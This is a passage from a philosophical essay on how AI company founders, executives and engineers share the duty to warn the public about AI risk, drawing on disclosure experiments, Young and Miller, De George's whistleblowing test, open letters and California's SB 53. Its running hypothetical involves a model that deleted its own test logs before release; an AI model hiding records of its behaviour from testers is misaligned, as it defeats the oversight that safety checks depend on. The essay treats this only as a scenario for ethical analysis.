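Profiting from a risk supports a duty to compensate the people it endangers, but the duty to warn them comes mainly from having chosen to create the risk. Suppose a fireworks maker stores gunpowder in a terraced street. The owner keeps the profits and the neighbours get only the danger, so it seems fair that the owner should owe them a great deal. But if the owner gave all the profits to a hospital, the neighbours would be in the same danger and the owner would still have to warn them. A niece who has inherited a tenth of the business and never heard of the gunpowder has also gained from the risk. Perhaps she should help to pay if the houses burn down, but she can't warn anyone about a danger she doesn't know exists.

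Gain does affect the duty to warn in one way, by changing what counts as a sacrifice. A seller who admits that a house has dry rot will get less for it, but that isn't a sacrifice, because the seller was never entitled to the higher price. The same may be true of some of Hallam's fortune. If an honest warning would take $2 billion off the value of Hallam's shares because investors had not understood the danger, Hallam can't count that loss as a cost of speaking. Investors might also panic and sell for less than the shares are worth, and that part of the loss would be a genuine cost. The same reasoning applies to Moss's shares but not to Moss's salary, which Moss earned honestly.

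There is also a case for making Hallam accept a larger genuine loss than Moss. People who profit from a dangerous activity should normally bear its burdens, including the burden of warning others. For example, a chemical company pays for its own sirens, and it would be unreasonable to ask the night watchman to contribute.

Nobody would be left to pay or receive compensation after extinction, so the founders must give any they owe in advance, perhaps by spending more on safety or sharing the profits widely. Amodei seems to accept something like this. Fore quotes his view that people at the forefront of the AI boom "should be willing to give away both their wealth and their power." The founders' pledges would give away most of their wealth, more than $100 billion in all, but not their control of the votes. The pledges also do not replace a warning, just as the fireworks maker's neighbours would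 not learn about the gunpowder from gifts to the hospital.

### Leaders who own no shares

Altman holds no direct equity in OpenAI, only what he calls a "tiny, tiny sliver of exposure" through an old investment. *Sam Altman says OpenAI will put its mission before its share price* (Dina, 2026) describes an interview in which he said there was nothing else he wanted to buy, and that he regretted not taking the stock because going without it had turned out to be "trust-destroying". Asked whether he did the job for power, he said this "would be closer to true". He also wanted to do interesting, influential work and leave a mark.

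The fairness claim seems to apply even to a leader who prefers power to money, because that leader still gets what they want while others bear the risk. A reasonable test is whether the person would lose the benefit if the company stopped. Altman would lose a good deal of influence if OpenAI closed, and Iqbal might lose the chance to be remembered for a great discovery.

The desire for power or reputation can bias people too. A founder can disclose how many shares they own more easily than how much they want to be the person who built superintelligence. This may be why Altman's lack of equity made people trust him less, since they assumed he had some other motive and could not tell how strong it was.

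Power also doesn't make speaking easier. A billionaire who loses the job still has the money, but a leader who cares most about being in charge could lose exactly that. That leader may find it harder to speak than a richer colleague would, but wanting to be in charge is a poor excuse for leaving people in danger.

### What happens when advisers admit a conflict

Medicine has some of the best evidence that personal gain and judgment are connected. Links Medicus' *Systematic Review* (2020) summarises a review which found that financial conflicts of interest are associated with favourable recommendations of drugs and devices, including in clinical guidelines and opinion pieces. Companies may prefer to hire doctors who already like their products, so this doesn't prove that the money changed anyone's mind, but it is a good reason to want to know who is being paid.

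The usual remedy is to make advisers declare their interests. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) found that this can make matters worse. In the experiment, which Cain's dissertation of the same name describes in detail, 147 students played either estimators, who guessed the value of six jars of coins, or advisers, who helped them. Estimators saw each jar for about ten seconds from three feet away. Advisers could examine it closely, and knew that it held between $10 and $30. Each adviser wrote down a suggested value for an estimator to read.

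The experimenters always paid estimators for accuracy. They paid one group of advisers for the estimator's accuracy too, but paid the others more when the estimator guessed too high. Estimators advised by some of these conflicted advisers saw a notice about the arrangement in large bold type under the suggestion. Advisers also gave a private best guess and earned a bonus if it was accurate. The jars were worth $18.16 on average.

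| Average per jar | Adviser paid for accuracy | Adviser paid for high guesses, not disclosed | Adviser paid for high guesses, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private guess | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

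Advisers with a conflict of interest suggested figures $3.32 above their private guesses when the estimator did not know about the conflict, and $7.10 above them when the estimator did. Disclosure raised the suggestions by $4, but estimators moved only about $2.50 further from the advice, a difference that was not statistically significant. So estimators made larger errors when they knew about the conflict.

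Cain gives two explanations for the advisers' behaviour. An adviser who expects the listener to discount the advice may exaggerate to make up for it, and one who has disclosed a conflict of interest may feel free to mislead, because the listener "has been warned". *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011), a later paper by the same team, examined both explanations.

One weakness of the coin-jar experiment is that even the advisers with no conflict guessed too low, so an inflated suggestion could be closer to the truth by accident. The average guess in the disclosed group was almost exactly right, although individual guesses varied widely. Cain and his colleagues therefore ran a second experiment with 261 people and four local houses, which had sold for between $175,000 and about $200,000. Each pair worked together for four rounds, and advisers copied out the disclosure by hand. Suggestions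 averaged about $204,000 from advisers paid for accuracy, $236,137 from those with a hidden conflict and $255,394 from those who disclosed one. Estimators now discounted the advice significantly, which helped them, but Cain reports that disclosure affected people's earnings much as it had in the first experiment.

Other researchers have found more encouraging results. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, describe experiments in which disclosure reduced bias when advisers could build a reputation, when listeners could punish bad advice, or when a professional norm called for putting clients first. Cain and Banker object that these experiments made it unrealistically obvious when an adviser was lying. Cain is defending his own earlier work, but the objection is good because a doctor who overprescribes a drug may honestly believe that it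 helps. Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, also gave advisers a reputation to protect in a coin-jar experiment, and concluded that compulsory disclosure can still make the problem worse. *Nothing to declare*, however, found that having to disclose conflicts leads advisers to avoid them.

### "I profit from this, and it is dangerous"

Suppose Hallam says this to a Senate committee. Disclosing the profit is better than hiding it, but the experiments suggest several ways it could go wrong. Hallam might feel that having warned the public makes the next training run acceptable. The senators might trust Hallam more, because listeners can take a disclosure as a sign of expertise, according to *The paradox of disclosure*. They might also feel awkward rejecting Hallam's advice in person. Cain and Banker note that this pressure eases when people can ignore the advice privately, as anyone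 reading about the hearing at home can.

A reputation for accuracy would give Hallam little reason to be careful. The estimators found out a few minutes later what a jar was worth, but nobody can check a one in ten chance of extinction that way, and if extinction happens, nobody will be left to judge the forecast. Hallam is much closer to the well-meaning doctor than to a student who knows that a jar can't hold more than $30.

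Unlike the estimators, the senators can't be sure whether a warning would help or hurt Hallam's interests. A frightening warning could drive away customers and investors. It could also make the product look powerful or lead to rules that suit the company. When Altman and Amodei raised the alarm in September, the Associated Press asked what they had to gain, and pointed to politics and the coming share listings (ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026)).

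The senators could judge each statement separately. If Hallam reveals that a model failed a safety test, the news will probably cost Hallam money, so the senators have less reason to doubt it. If Hallam adds that careful companies like this one should therefore keep building, the advice protects Hallam's fortune and deserves more suspicion. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, treats Amodei similarly. He believes that Amodei's fear is genuine, but argues that his proposals for regulation all benefit Anthropic and that he was "not worried enough to delay going public." Karpf doesn't have to think Amodei is lying, because a person can sincerely reach the conclusion that pays best.

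Hallam's profit therefore creates a separate duty to disclose it, but does little to strengthen the duty to warn. The profit also widens the duty to find out, because someone with a motive to overlook bad news should look harder for it. "I profit from this" is too vague to be much use, so Hallam should say roughly how much money Hallam would personally lose from a year's pause.

### What speaking would cost Hallam, Iqbal and Moss

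Suppose Hallam owns $20 billion of shares, Iqbal $200 million and Moss $4 million, and that a frank warning from any of them would lower the share price by 10%. Hallam would lose $2 billion and Iqbal $20 million. Moss would probably also be out of a job, and would then forfeit the $3 million of shares that have not vested. With a $100,000 loss on the rest, Moss would lose $3.1 million altogether. These figures are invented, and an engineer's warning might not move the price at all.

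Hallam loses about 645 times as much money as Moss, but only 10% of the shares' value, while Moss loses 78%. The percentage lost is a better guide to hardship than the dollar amount, but it is imperfect because hardship depends most on what the person has left to live on. If Hallam lost half of everything, $10 billion would remain and daily life would hardly change. Somebody with $40,000 in savings who lost half might be unable to pay the rent after a few months out of work.

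If we measure loss as hardship, wealth lowers *c* (what a person would lose by speaking) but does not raise *k* (the largest loss that person is obliged to accept). The public can therefore ask Hallam to give up far more money than Moss without asking Hallam to suffer more. The claim about loss supports a duty to warn and explains why Hallam has fewer excuses for silence, but it does not make Hallam's duty more stringent.

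People who speak out can lose things other than money. Moss may lose friends and a good reference, and perhaps the right to stay in the country if a visa depends on the job. Iqbal may keep the job but no longer be invited to the meetings where the company makes its plans. Hallam could lose control of the company, unless the founders hold most of the votes, as they do at Anthropic. If the founders there vote together, outside shareholders can't outvote them for being too frank.

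### The shares Coxon gave up

Coxon left Anthropic before any of his shares vested, and he told Mills that he no longer had "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation." His first shares would have vested two months later, in early November, shortly before the listing. He still holds equity in OpenAI.

Mills gives no value for either holding. Anthropic's average of $44 million per employee is a poor guide to what a new hire would have received. Nobody can tell what share of his wealth he gave up without knowing the value of his OpenAI equity. If it is worth a lot, he may have given up a large sum but only a modest part of his wealth. A colleague with no other savings who gave up the same shares would have made a bigger sacrifice.

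His OpenAI equity is also a conflict of interest, since he could benefit from damaging a rival. But he accused OpenAI too, and the temporary ban on more capable models that he suggested would probably reduce the value of his shares. His remaining stake therefore makes his warning slightly more credible.

Mills observes that other researchers who resigned over safety had worked for years, presumably waiting for their stock to vest. Waiting is understandable, but a vesting schedule gives people a reason to delay a warning. Hallam could weaken that reason by letting employees who resign over safety keep the next instalment of their shares.

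### When junior staff are millionaires

Focusing on Hallam's fortune may overlook how rich the engineers are. Karpf says he keeps seeing Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, and many of the company's staff now own shares worth millions. Financial gain may distinguish people who work in AI from the public much more than it distinguishes leaders from junior staff.

An employee with $10 million can bear the consequences of speaking out largely as well as a founder with $20 billion. The founder has 2,000 times as much, but neither needs another job. Limits on selling stock do not change this much, because an employee with $10 million of stock could have sold $1 million of it on the first day. Speaking out would not ruin that employee, though it could still end their career and lose them most of their fortune.

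The objection also applies to bias. An engineer whose entire savings are in one company's shares may find it as hard to think clearly about that company as its founder does. The engineer should disclose those shares when speaking about AI in public.

Fairness still gives the founder a somewhat greater duty than the researcher, mostly because the founder chose to impose the risk and partly because the founder has gained far more. If Hallam and a long-serving engineer each owned $50 million of shares, Hallam would still owe the public more for having ordered the training run.

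Not every junior employee is rich, either. Coxon had no vested Anthropic shares after four months, and OpenAI's staff can't yet sell theirs on a stock exchange. A new engineer with student loans and no vested shares has much the same excuse for staying quiet as a junior employee in any other industry, though a colleague who joined in 2021 may have almost no excuse.

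## How the four grounds combine and what ordinary researchers still owe

What an engineer owes depends partly on the engineer's savings, but also on what the engineer knows, who would listen, and how much say the engineer had in creating the danger. Different people can have the stronger duty on different grounds. Hallam has the authority and the audience but may never have heard of the empty logs, while Moss has the logs but no audience. The political philosophers Iris Marion Young and David Miller worked on the general question of how to divide responsibility for a serious problem among people who differ in several ways.

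### Young and Miller

In *Responsibility and Global Justice*, Young (2005) argued that everyone whose actions help to keep the sweatshop system going, including shoppers, shares a responsibility to change it, whether or not they are at fault. An order from the American retailer J.C. Penney might pass through an importer, a Philippine exporter and a contractor before it reached a factory, and firms in such a chain often say that competition leaves them little choice. Young still blamed the manager who hires thugs to beat workers. Since nobody can change such a system alone, the shared responsibility is mainly to organise with others.

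Shared responsibility need not be equal. Young's later book, *Responsibility for Justice*, named four things people can use to work out their part, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Global Justice* explains each one. *Power* is influence over the process. *Privilege* is the ability to absorb the cost of change, as a middle-class shopper can pay more for a shirt and someone on the minimum wage can't. *Interest* means standing to gain from the change, which gives even the sweatshop workers some responsibility, unless acting on it would take an extraordinary sacrifice. *Collective ability* comes from belonging to an already organised group, such as a union.

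Miller argued that we have to hold somebody responsible for relieving suffering, because it is "morally intolerable" to let it continue when somebody could relieve it (quoted in Brooks 2011, *Rethinking Remedial Responsibilities*). In *Distributing responsibilities* (2001), he gave four connections that could make a person responsible. The person may have caused the trouble, be morally to blame for it, be able to put it right, or belong to the same community as the people in trouble. By 2007 he had added people who benefit from the trouble and people whose own choices brought it about, whether or not they are to blame. He offered no formula for cases where different people have different connections.

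| | Young | Miller |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Not listed, though the workers' interest counts partly because they know the harm best | Part of being able to help, and of being to blame |
| Authority | Power | Causing the harm, being to blame, being able to help |
| Platform | Power and collective ability | Being able to help |
| Gain | Privilege | Benefit, from 2007 |

The last row doesn't show that Young and Miller disagree about why Hallam's fortune matters. Young thinks it matters because it means Hallam can afford to speak, which takes away Hallam's excuses for silence. For Miller, it is fair to ask more of Hallam because the fortune comes from the activity that endangers everyone else.

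Young and Miller also disagree about who can be responsible. On Young's theory, only people who take part in the harmful process are. Gunnemyr, in *Why the Social Connection Model Fails*, points out that Young never said whether shareholders who sell all their shares are still responsible. The same question arises for a researcher who resigns. Gunnemyr thinks taking part isn't necessary, and imagines a community of scientists, cut off from the world economy for years, who could easily improve conditions in its garment factories. It seems they should, although they have never bought the clothes made there. The walker at the broken bridge is in the same position. Miller's theory therefore works better for warnings, because a researcher who resigns still knows what they saw in the logs.

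But a theory that assigns responsibility for putting things right may assign it to the wrong person. Brooks objects in *Cosmopolitanism and Distributing Responsibilities* that Miller's theory may leave a state that caused suffering with no responsibility to remedy it. If Moss is best placed to raise the alarm, then under Miller's theory Moss might be responsible for doing so and Hallam might have no responsibility. Young's theory avoids this because, on her view, one person's responsibility never cancels another's.

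Neither of them made knowledge a separate ground, probably because sweatshops and poverty are not secrets. But somebody who knows nothing has nothing to warn the public about, however powerful, famous or rich they are. Strength on the other grounds can't make up for having no knowledge or no audience, which is a reason to multiply some of the grounds instead of adding them.

### A worked comparison

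Miller noticed that "capacity" mixes up how much good a person can do with how great a burden it would be for them. The strongest swimmer on the beach may also be terrified of the water. In a passage quoted in *The Capacity to Aid* (Ballivian 2019), Miller says we therefore have to begin "by weighing effectiveness against cost". We can do the same for Hallam, Iqbal and Moss, though every number below is invented.

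Suppose the company is about to release the model that deleted its logs, and there is a 20% chance that the release causes an accident that kills ten people. Hallam has read Moss's report and decided to go ahead anyway. Hallam, Moss and Iqbal could each warn the public. The good a warning does is the chance that the people who could act on it hear and believe it, multiplied by how far the risk falls if they act. The platform of the person giving the warning mostly determines that chance, and their knowledge mostly determines how far the risk falls. Hallam and Moss can both show people the logs, so acting on a warning from either would cut the risk by 10 percentage points. Iqbal has seen only a summary, so acting on a warning from Iqbal would cut it by 6 points.

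Suppose also that anybody must accept up to five months of hardship to lower this risk by one percentage point. Authority and gain raise that figure. Hallam ordered the release and profits most from it, so Hallam's figure doubles. Iqbal has influence and a good deal of stock, so Iqbal's rises by half. The result is *k*, the largest loss each person must accept. We compare it with *c*, the loss each would actually suffer.

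| | Hallam | Iqbal | Moss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of being believed | 30% | 30% | 1% |
| Fall in risk if hearers act (points) | 10 | 6 | 10 |
| Expected fall in risk (points) | 3 | 1.8 | 0.1 |
| Hardship anyone would have to accept (months) | 15 | 9 | 0.5 |
| Multiplier for authority and gain | 2 | 1.5 | 1 |
| *k* (months) | 30 | 13.5 | 0.5 |
| *c* (months) | 3 | 12 | 18 |

Hallam must speak, by a wide margin. Iqbal must speak too, but only because the multiplier raises 9 months to 13.5, which is more than 12. Moss may stay silent. If Hallam had never heard of the logs, the second number would be zero, and so would the result, whatever the multiplier. Hallam would then have no duty to warn about the logs, but would still have a duty to find out about them. The result is also near zero for an engineer whom nobody will ever hear.

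One change can reorder the three. If Hallam has a reputation for hype and the chance of being believed drops from 30% to 10%, Hallam's *k* falls to 10 months and Iqbal's duty becomes the most stringent. (Their duties are equally stringent when Hallam's chance is 13.5%.) If instead a Senate committee is already investigating the company and has asked to see test logs, Moss's chance of being believed might rise from 1% to 65%. Moss's *k* would then be 32.5 months, higher than Hallam's 30 and well above the 18 that speaking would cost. Moss would have to speak and would have the most stringent duty in the company, even though Moss's rank, pay and knowledge had not changed.

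Hallam would still have the highest *k*, at 15 months, and would still have to speak without the multipliers, which a critic could say assume the conclusion. In this example, Hallam's duty comes mostly from having a platform and being comfortable. The case for a multiplier rests on examples like the quarry owner, who must give up more to warn walkers than a stranger would have to, because the owner chose to light the fuse.

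The arithmetic gives strange results when the danger is extinction. With eight billion people alive, a warning that lowered the chance of extinction by one in a billion would save eight lives on average. If saving a tenth of a life requires five months of hardship, as in the example, Moss would owe 400 months, or about 33 years, to save eight lives. Hallam, who is 30 times as likely to be believed, would owe 1,000 years.

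Few people believe that morality can demand this. If there is a limit to what anyone must sacrifice, however much is at stake, then a danger as large as extinction may require everyone to sacrifice up to that limit. Hallam's bigger audience would then no longer make Hallam's duty more stringent than Moss's, though it could when the danger is smaller. Hallam's authority and gain might still make it more stringent, if people who impose a risk on others have a higher limit than people who don't.

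A one-in-a-billion chance is also impossible to estimate. An effect that small could as easily be harmful, for instance if an alarming post persuaded a rival government to speed up. High stakes can therefore turn a small chance of helping into a duty for Moss only if there is some identifiable way that speaking would help, such as a committee that wants the logs.

### What 272 experts thought

The largest recent survey of opinion about who is responsible for AI risks is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026). It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and may then change their answers. The survey ran for three rounds in late 2025 with 272 experts. For each of 24 risks, experts rated how responsible seven kinds of actor were for addressing it, from 1 (not at all responsible) to 5 (primarily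 responsible).

The study defined responsibility as a combination of three things. *Obligation* was how far an actor should lead or start efforts to address the risk, *capability* was whether it had the skills and resources to do so, and *causal influence* was how much it contributed to the harm. The last two closely resemble Miller's connections. The definition did not include gain.

Developers of general-purpose AI received median ratings of 4 or 5 for nearly all the risks, and so did governments, regulators and standards bodies. Members of the public affected by AI mostly received 2 or 3, although the experts considered them and AI users the most vulnerable. One participant wrote that affected people lack "the agency and systemic leverage to mitigate risk", and that holding them responsible would misplace accountability.

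These ratings support the idea that responsibility follows power more than exposure to harm, which fits poorly with Young's view that having an interest in change adds to one's responsibility. They do not show that Hallam owes more than Moss, because the experts rated kinds of organisation, and the chief executive and the junior engineer both count as "developer". The experts were also rating responsibility for addressing risks, and warning is only a part of that. Because they gave one rating for all three components, nobody can tell whether a developer's 5 reflects what it causes or what it could fix.

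The results do bear on whether one individual's responsibility reduces another's. The experts rated both developers and governments near the top of the scale for the same risks, so they evidently didn't treat responsibility as a fixed amount to be divided.

### Why Hallam's larger duty doesn't shrink Moss's

Some kinds of responsibility do have a fixed total, so the more one person takes on, the less the others owe. If an accident does $10 million of damage and Hallam pays $6 million, the others owe $4 million between them. Iwaki (2024), in *Economic Misery, Ecological Unsustainability, and the Remedial Responsibility of the Global Affluent*, calls this way of thinking reparatory. We look back at who contributed to the harm or benefited from it, and assign each of them a proportional share. In remedial thinking, which Iwaki finds in both Miller and Young, we start from a problem that urgently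 needs solving and ask who can help solve it.

A duty to warn is remedial in that its purpose is for people to learn of the danger in time. There is no fixed amount of warning to divide, so a greater duty for leaders does not by itself reduce what researchers owe. Young similarly argued that convicting the thugs who beat workers in the factories does not absolve the companies that sell the clothes or the people who wear them. The scores that measure how decisive each person is don't have to add up to a fixed total either.

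Hallam can reduce Moss's duty by actually warning the public, but the duty isn't reduced merely because warning them is the chief executive's job. Once Hallam has published the logs and explained what they mean, Moss has little left to tell and may only have to confirm Hallam's account. If Hallam does nothing, the public is as ignorant as if Hallam had no duty, and Moss has just as much reason to speak. Moss may even have more, because there is now nobody else to rely on.

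Moss can still reasonably give Hallam the first chance to speak, since Hallam would reach more people and suffer less for it. How long Moss should wait depends on how close the danger is. If the release is six months away, a few weeks is fair. If Moss finds the empty logs on Wednesday and the release is on Friday, a fair chance may mean one evening. Young thought that responsibility leaves people some freedom over how to meet it, much as parents must make sure their children learn to swim but can choose which summer, but Moss has much less of that freedom the night before the release.

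While waiting, Moss has several duties that require little sacrifice. Moss should put the finding in writing, with the decisive fact at the top, so that nobody higher up can mistake a model that deletes its records for a logging fault. If the team lead does not pass it on, Moss should send it to the head of testing, to Iqbal and to the board. Moss should keep the evidence safe, and must not tell an outside evaluator or an official that the test went well. The hard question of whether Moss must go outside the company arises only if all this fails.

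Some junior researchers have good reasons not to go public. Gunnemyr separates people whom circumstances excuse from those whose duty is outweighed by something else. Enslaved workers who would be badly hurt if they resisted are excused. A garment worker who would lose the wage that feeds the family by joining a union does have a duty, but the family's needs outweigh it. An engineer at an AI company is nearly always in the second position. If Moss supports two parents and would lose a visa along with the job, that may outweigh the duty to go public. But Moss would still have the duty, and should look for a less risky way to serve the same purpose, perhaps by showing the logs to a colleague who has savings and doesn't need a visa.

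### De George's test for whistleblowing

The American philosopher Richard De George proposed the best-known answer to the hard question in 1981. He was writing about the Ford Pinto, a car whose fuel tank could rupture and catch fire when another car hit it from behind. Some critics had said Ford's engineers should have warned the public. De George thought engineers had to report safety problems to management but were not normally obliged to insist that management agree with them.

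On his account, an engineer is *permitted* to go public when three conditions hold: the product threatens serious and considerable harm to the public, the engineer has told a superior, and, having got nowhere, the engineer has exhausted the channels inside the company, including the board. Going public becomes *obligatory* only if the engineer also has documents that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer and strong evidence that publicity will prevent the harm.

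Moss meets the first two conditions, and could meet the third given enough time. The second set of logs satisfies the fourth. Moss fails the fifth, because someone with a 1% chance of being believed can't have strong evidence that speaking will work. De George would therefore permit Moss to speak once the board has refused to listen, but would not require it.

Several philosophers have objected that this asks too little. Kenneth Alpern replied in 1983 that engineers must take care not to contribute to serious harm, even at considerable personal sacrifice, and that those who play a more critical part in producing the harm must take greater care. His view comes very close to implying that Hallam owes more than Iqbal, and Iqbal more than Moss. Michael Davis argued in 1996 that De George had treated the whistleblower as a kind of good Samaritan, when most whistleblowers work for the organisation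 doing wrong and must speak out to avoid complicity. Davis's description fits Moss better than De George's does, because Moss maintains the tests that the company relies on to call the model safe.

The fourth and fifth conditions also give the wrong answer in the bridge case. Someone who hears a crash in the fog has no documents and no strong evidence that the driver will brake, but must wave anyway. Applied to extinction, the demand for documents would excuse practically everyone in the industry, including Hallam, because nobody can document a one in ten guess about the next decade. It would be better to let the required evidence vary with the stakes. A moderate chance of being right and of being believed is enough when the danger is great and warning is easy, but it is fair to want more of both when speaking would end a career.

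De George's conditions help prevent false alarms, which hurt people, because an engineer who has to collect evidence and go to the board first will catch some mistakes. But this assumes that the engineer has time and a board that will listen. The conditions also do little to restrain Hallam, who has only the board to go to first.

### The Right to Warn letter and the law

On 4 June 2024, a few weeks after the row over OpenAI's exit agreements, thirteen people tried to change these conditions with an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven were current or former OpenAI employees, and the other two were one current and one former employee of Google DeepMind. Six signed anonymously. The letter mentioned human extinction among the risks, but mostly it asked companies to let people warn. It argued that current and former employees were among the few people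 who could hold the companies to account, and that ordinary whistleblower laws were of limited help because they focus on illegal activity, while much of what worried the signers was legal.

The letter asked companies for four commitments:

- to drop agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and not to punish such criticism by withholding vested equity
- to create an anonymous way of raising concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation
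- to support a culture of open criticism
- not to retaliate against employees who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed

The fourth is roughly De George's third condition turned into a promise from the employer.

California wrote part of this into law with Senate Bill 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025 and which took effect on 1 January 2026. It bars frontier developers from silencing or punishing certain employees who report, with reasonable cause, that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the Act. A catastrophic risk is, broadly, one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in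 a single incident. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous internal channel for reporting and update them monthly.

"Reasonable cause" is a much lower standard than having documents that would convince an impartial observer, so the Act protects many people whom De George would not oblige to speak. But it covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. That probably includes Moss, who maintains safety tests, but probably not a researcher like Coxon, who worked on pretraining. The Act protects reports to the state's attorney general, to federal authorities and to certain people inside the company, but doesn't mention newspapers or X.

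Other lawmakers have drawn the lines differently. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, as introduced by Senator Chuck Grassley in May 2025, covered employees and contractors generally, though it too was about reports to officials, to Congress and within the company. The European Union's whistleblower directive can protect a person who goes straight to the public when there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, but only if the information concerns a breach of EU law, and training a dangerous model does not necessarily breach any law.

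These laws change what juniors owe as well as what they risk. Before 2026, Moss could say that writing to the attorney general might lead to dismissal, with little hope of redress. Now that the law forbids the company to retaliate, *c* is lower for that letter, and not sending it is hard to justify. But *c* is about the same as before for telling the public. The laws give Hallam almost no protection, but Hallam hardly needs it, having never had to fear a manager.

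### Pacing the Frontier

De George applied his conditions to each engineer separately, and almost any engineer acting alone will fail the fifth. Fifty engineers acting together might pass it, since a group is harder to dismiss as cranks. Its members are also harder to fire. Young argued that people can meet some responsibilities only by joining with others, which makes "nobody would listen to me" a weaker excuse than it sounds. Moss may have a duty to look for colleagues who would join in a warning before having any duty to post.

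The letter *Pacing the Frontier*, published on 28 July 2026, is by far the largest example. The later list in akrolsmir contains the names of 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies. The letter warned of "a real risk" that, as AI takes over more of AI research, AI capabilities will accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. It also said that companies and countries are under intense pressure not to slow down on their own, and that the world lacks the tools to slow everyone down together.

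In their letter, the signers asked only that Washington back international work on technical tools and forms of governance that would let the world "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not ask anyone to pause or slow down now (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). The letter includes no probability of catastrophe and no mention of extinction, though some signers went further in personal comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI, for example, wrote of a "deadly race" that no individual actor was willing to stop unilaterally.

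Senior leaders signed the letter too, including Dario Amodei and his co-founders Jared Kaplan, who is Anthropic's chief science officer, and Jack Clark. So did the chief scientists of OpenAI, Meta and Thinking Machines. Stan reports that Anthropic and OpenAI officially endorsed the letter. For an engineer at either company, signing was far less risky than signing the 2024 letter had been, although many signers still preferred to stay anonymous.

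However, the need for leaders' signatures limited what the letter could include. A text that a chief executive, a company's lawyers and a thousand engineers can all accept will tend to leave out what the most worried of them would have included. Six weeks later Coxon, speaking alone, said much of what the letter had left out. Signing a joint letter may therefore fulfil only part of a junior's duty to warn, particularly if the junior knows something specific, such as what is in the logs, that no general statement would include.

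Signing meets less of a leader's duty. Amodei's name counts the same on the list as the newest engineer's, but leaders can do more to act on what they sign. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote beside his signature that he would like companies to start designing ways to coordinate voluntarily, before the government gets involved. An engineer who agrees can sign and perhaps press a manager, while a chief executive can also call the other chief executives.

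## The 2023 statement and later warnings judged as warnings

In May 2023, some of the company heads and staff who later signed *Pacing the Frontier* signed a one-sentence statement about the risk of extinction from AI. The leaders have since warned of the danger in testimony, essays and speeches. These warnings fulfil a duty to warn only if they give the people in danger something they can use.

### What an adequate warning contains

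Suppose an engineer at a dam comes to think that it may burst. To warn the town below adequately, the engineer must:

- name the danger and explain how it could come about
- say how likely it seems
- reach the people who live there
- reach them in time
- tell them what they can do

The explanation lets other people check the claim. If the engineer says that water is seeping through the east wall, a second engineer can inspect it, and the residents will know that a muddy stream below the wall is a bad sign. They wouldn't know what to look for if the engineer said only that something terrible may happen at the dam.

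Likelihood matters because precautions can do harm. Suppose a burst would kill 100 people, and moving the hospital's patients in a hurry would kill one person on average. The mayor should evacuate the town only if the chance of a burst is above 1%. "There is a serious risk" could mean 0.1% or 20%, so the mayor couldn't decide from that alone. The engineer doesn't need to give an exact figure. "Somewhere between 5% and 30%" would be enough, because the whole range is above 1%.

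How early a warning must come depends on who has to act. A resident needs an hour to leave and a mayor needs a day to find buses, but a council that wants to strengthen the dam needs years. Governments that want to regulate AI also need years. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and it did not enter into force until August 2024.

Some good warnings, such as the walker's wave at the broken bridge, lack several of these elements. Explanations and probabilities matter more when the response is expensive and many of the people warned doubt the danger, and both are true of AI.

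### One sentence in May 2023

The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published the statement on 30 May 2023. Its signers agreed to a single sentence: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..."

Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, signed. So did Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had shared the Turing Award, computer science's top prize. Other signers included Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, and executives from Microsoft and Google. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) noted that Meta's leaders did not sign. The center's *Statement on AI Risk* lists two co-founders of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, among the signers.

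The organisers wanted to open up discussion, because people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks. They also wanted to create *common knowledge* of how many experts were worried, meaning that everyone would know it, know that everyone else knew it, and so on. A public list of names can therefore encourage people to voice private fears, as the replies to Coxon later did.

As a warning, the sentence did well on reach and timing. Newspapers around the world reported it more than three years before Coxon resigned. It named a danger but did not explain how AI could cause extinction or say how likely that was. The comparison with pandemics and nuclear war concerns priority, so a person who thought the chance was one in 1,000 could sign it as honestly as a person who thought it was one in two. The phrase "global priority" does not specify what anyone should do. Dan Hendrycks,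 the Center's director, added a little in the press release by calling for the level of effort that countries had put into reducing the risk of nuclear war.

Hendrycks has a good defence of the omissions. According to holo.mg's *AI Poses Extinction Risk, Industry Leaders Warn in Open Letter*, he told the New York Times that the statement was short to unite experts who might disagree about specifics. If 1,000 experts would sign the bare sentence, and each added claim about odds, dates or remedies put off a fifth of those who remained, only about 330 would sign a version with five such claims. A short text with many signatories is better for creating common knowledge than a long one with few. The organisers wrote in their announcement, *Statement on AI Extinction*, that they hoped to make the subject respectable enough to discuss, which is a smaller aim than telling people everything they needed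 to know.

But this defends the statement better than it defends the chief executives who signed it. Signing may have been the best warning available to an engineer whom no newspaper would quote. Altman, Hassabis or Amodei could have published a fuller warning the same week, with their own estimates and reasons, and reached nearly as many people. *Pacing the Frontier* later showed that a joint statement can include personal comments.

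### What Altman and Amodei told senators

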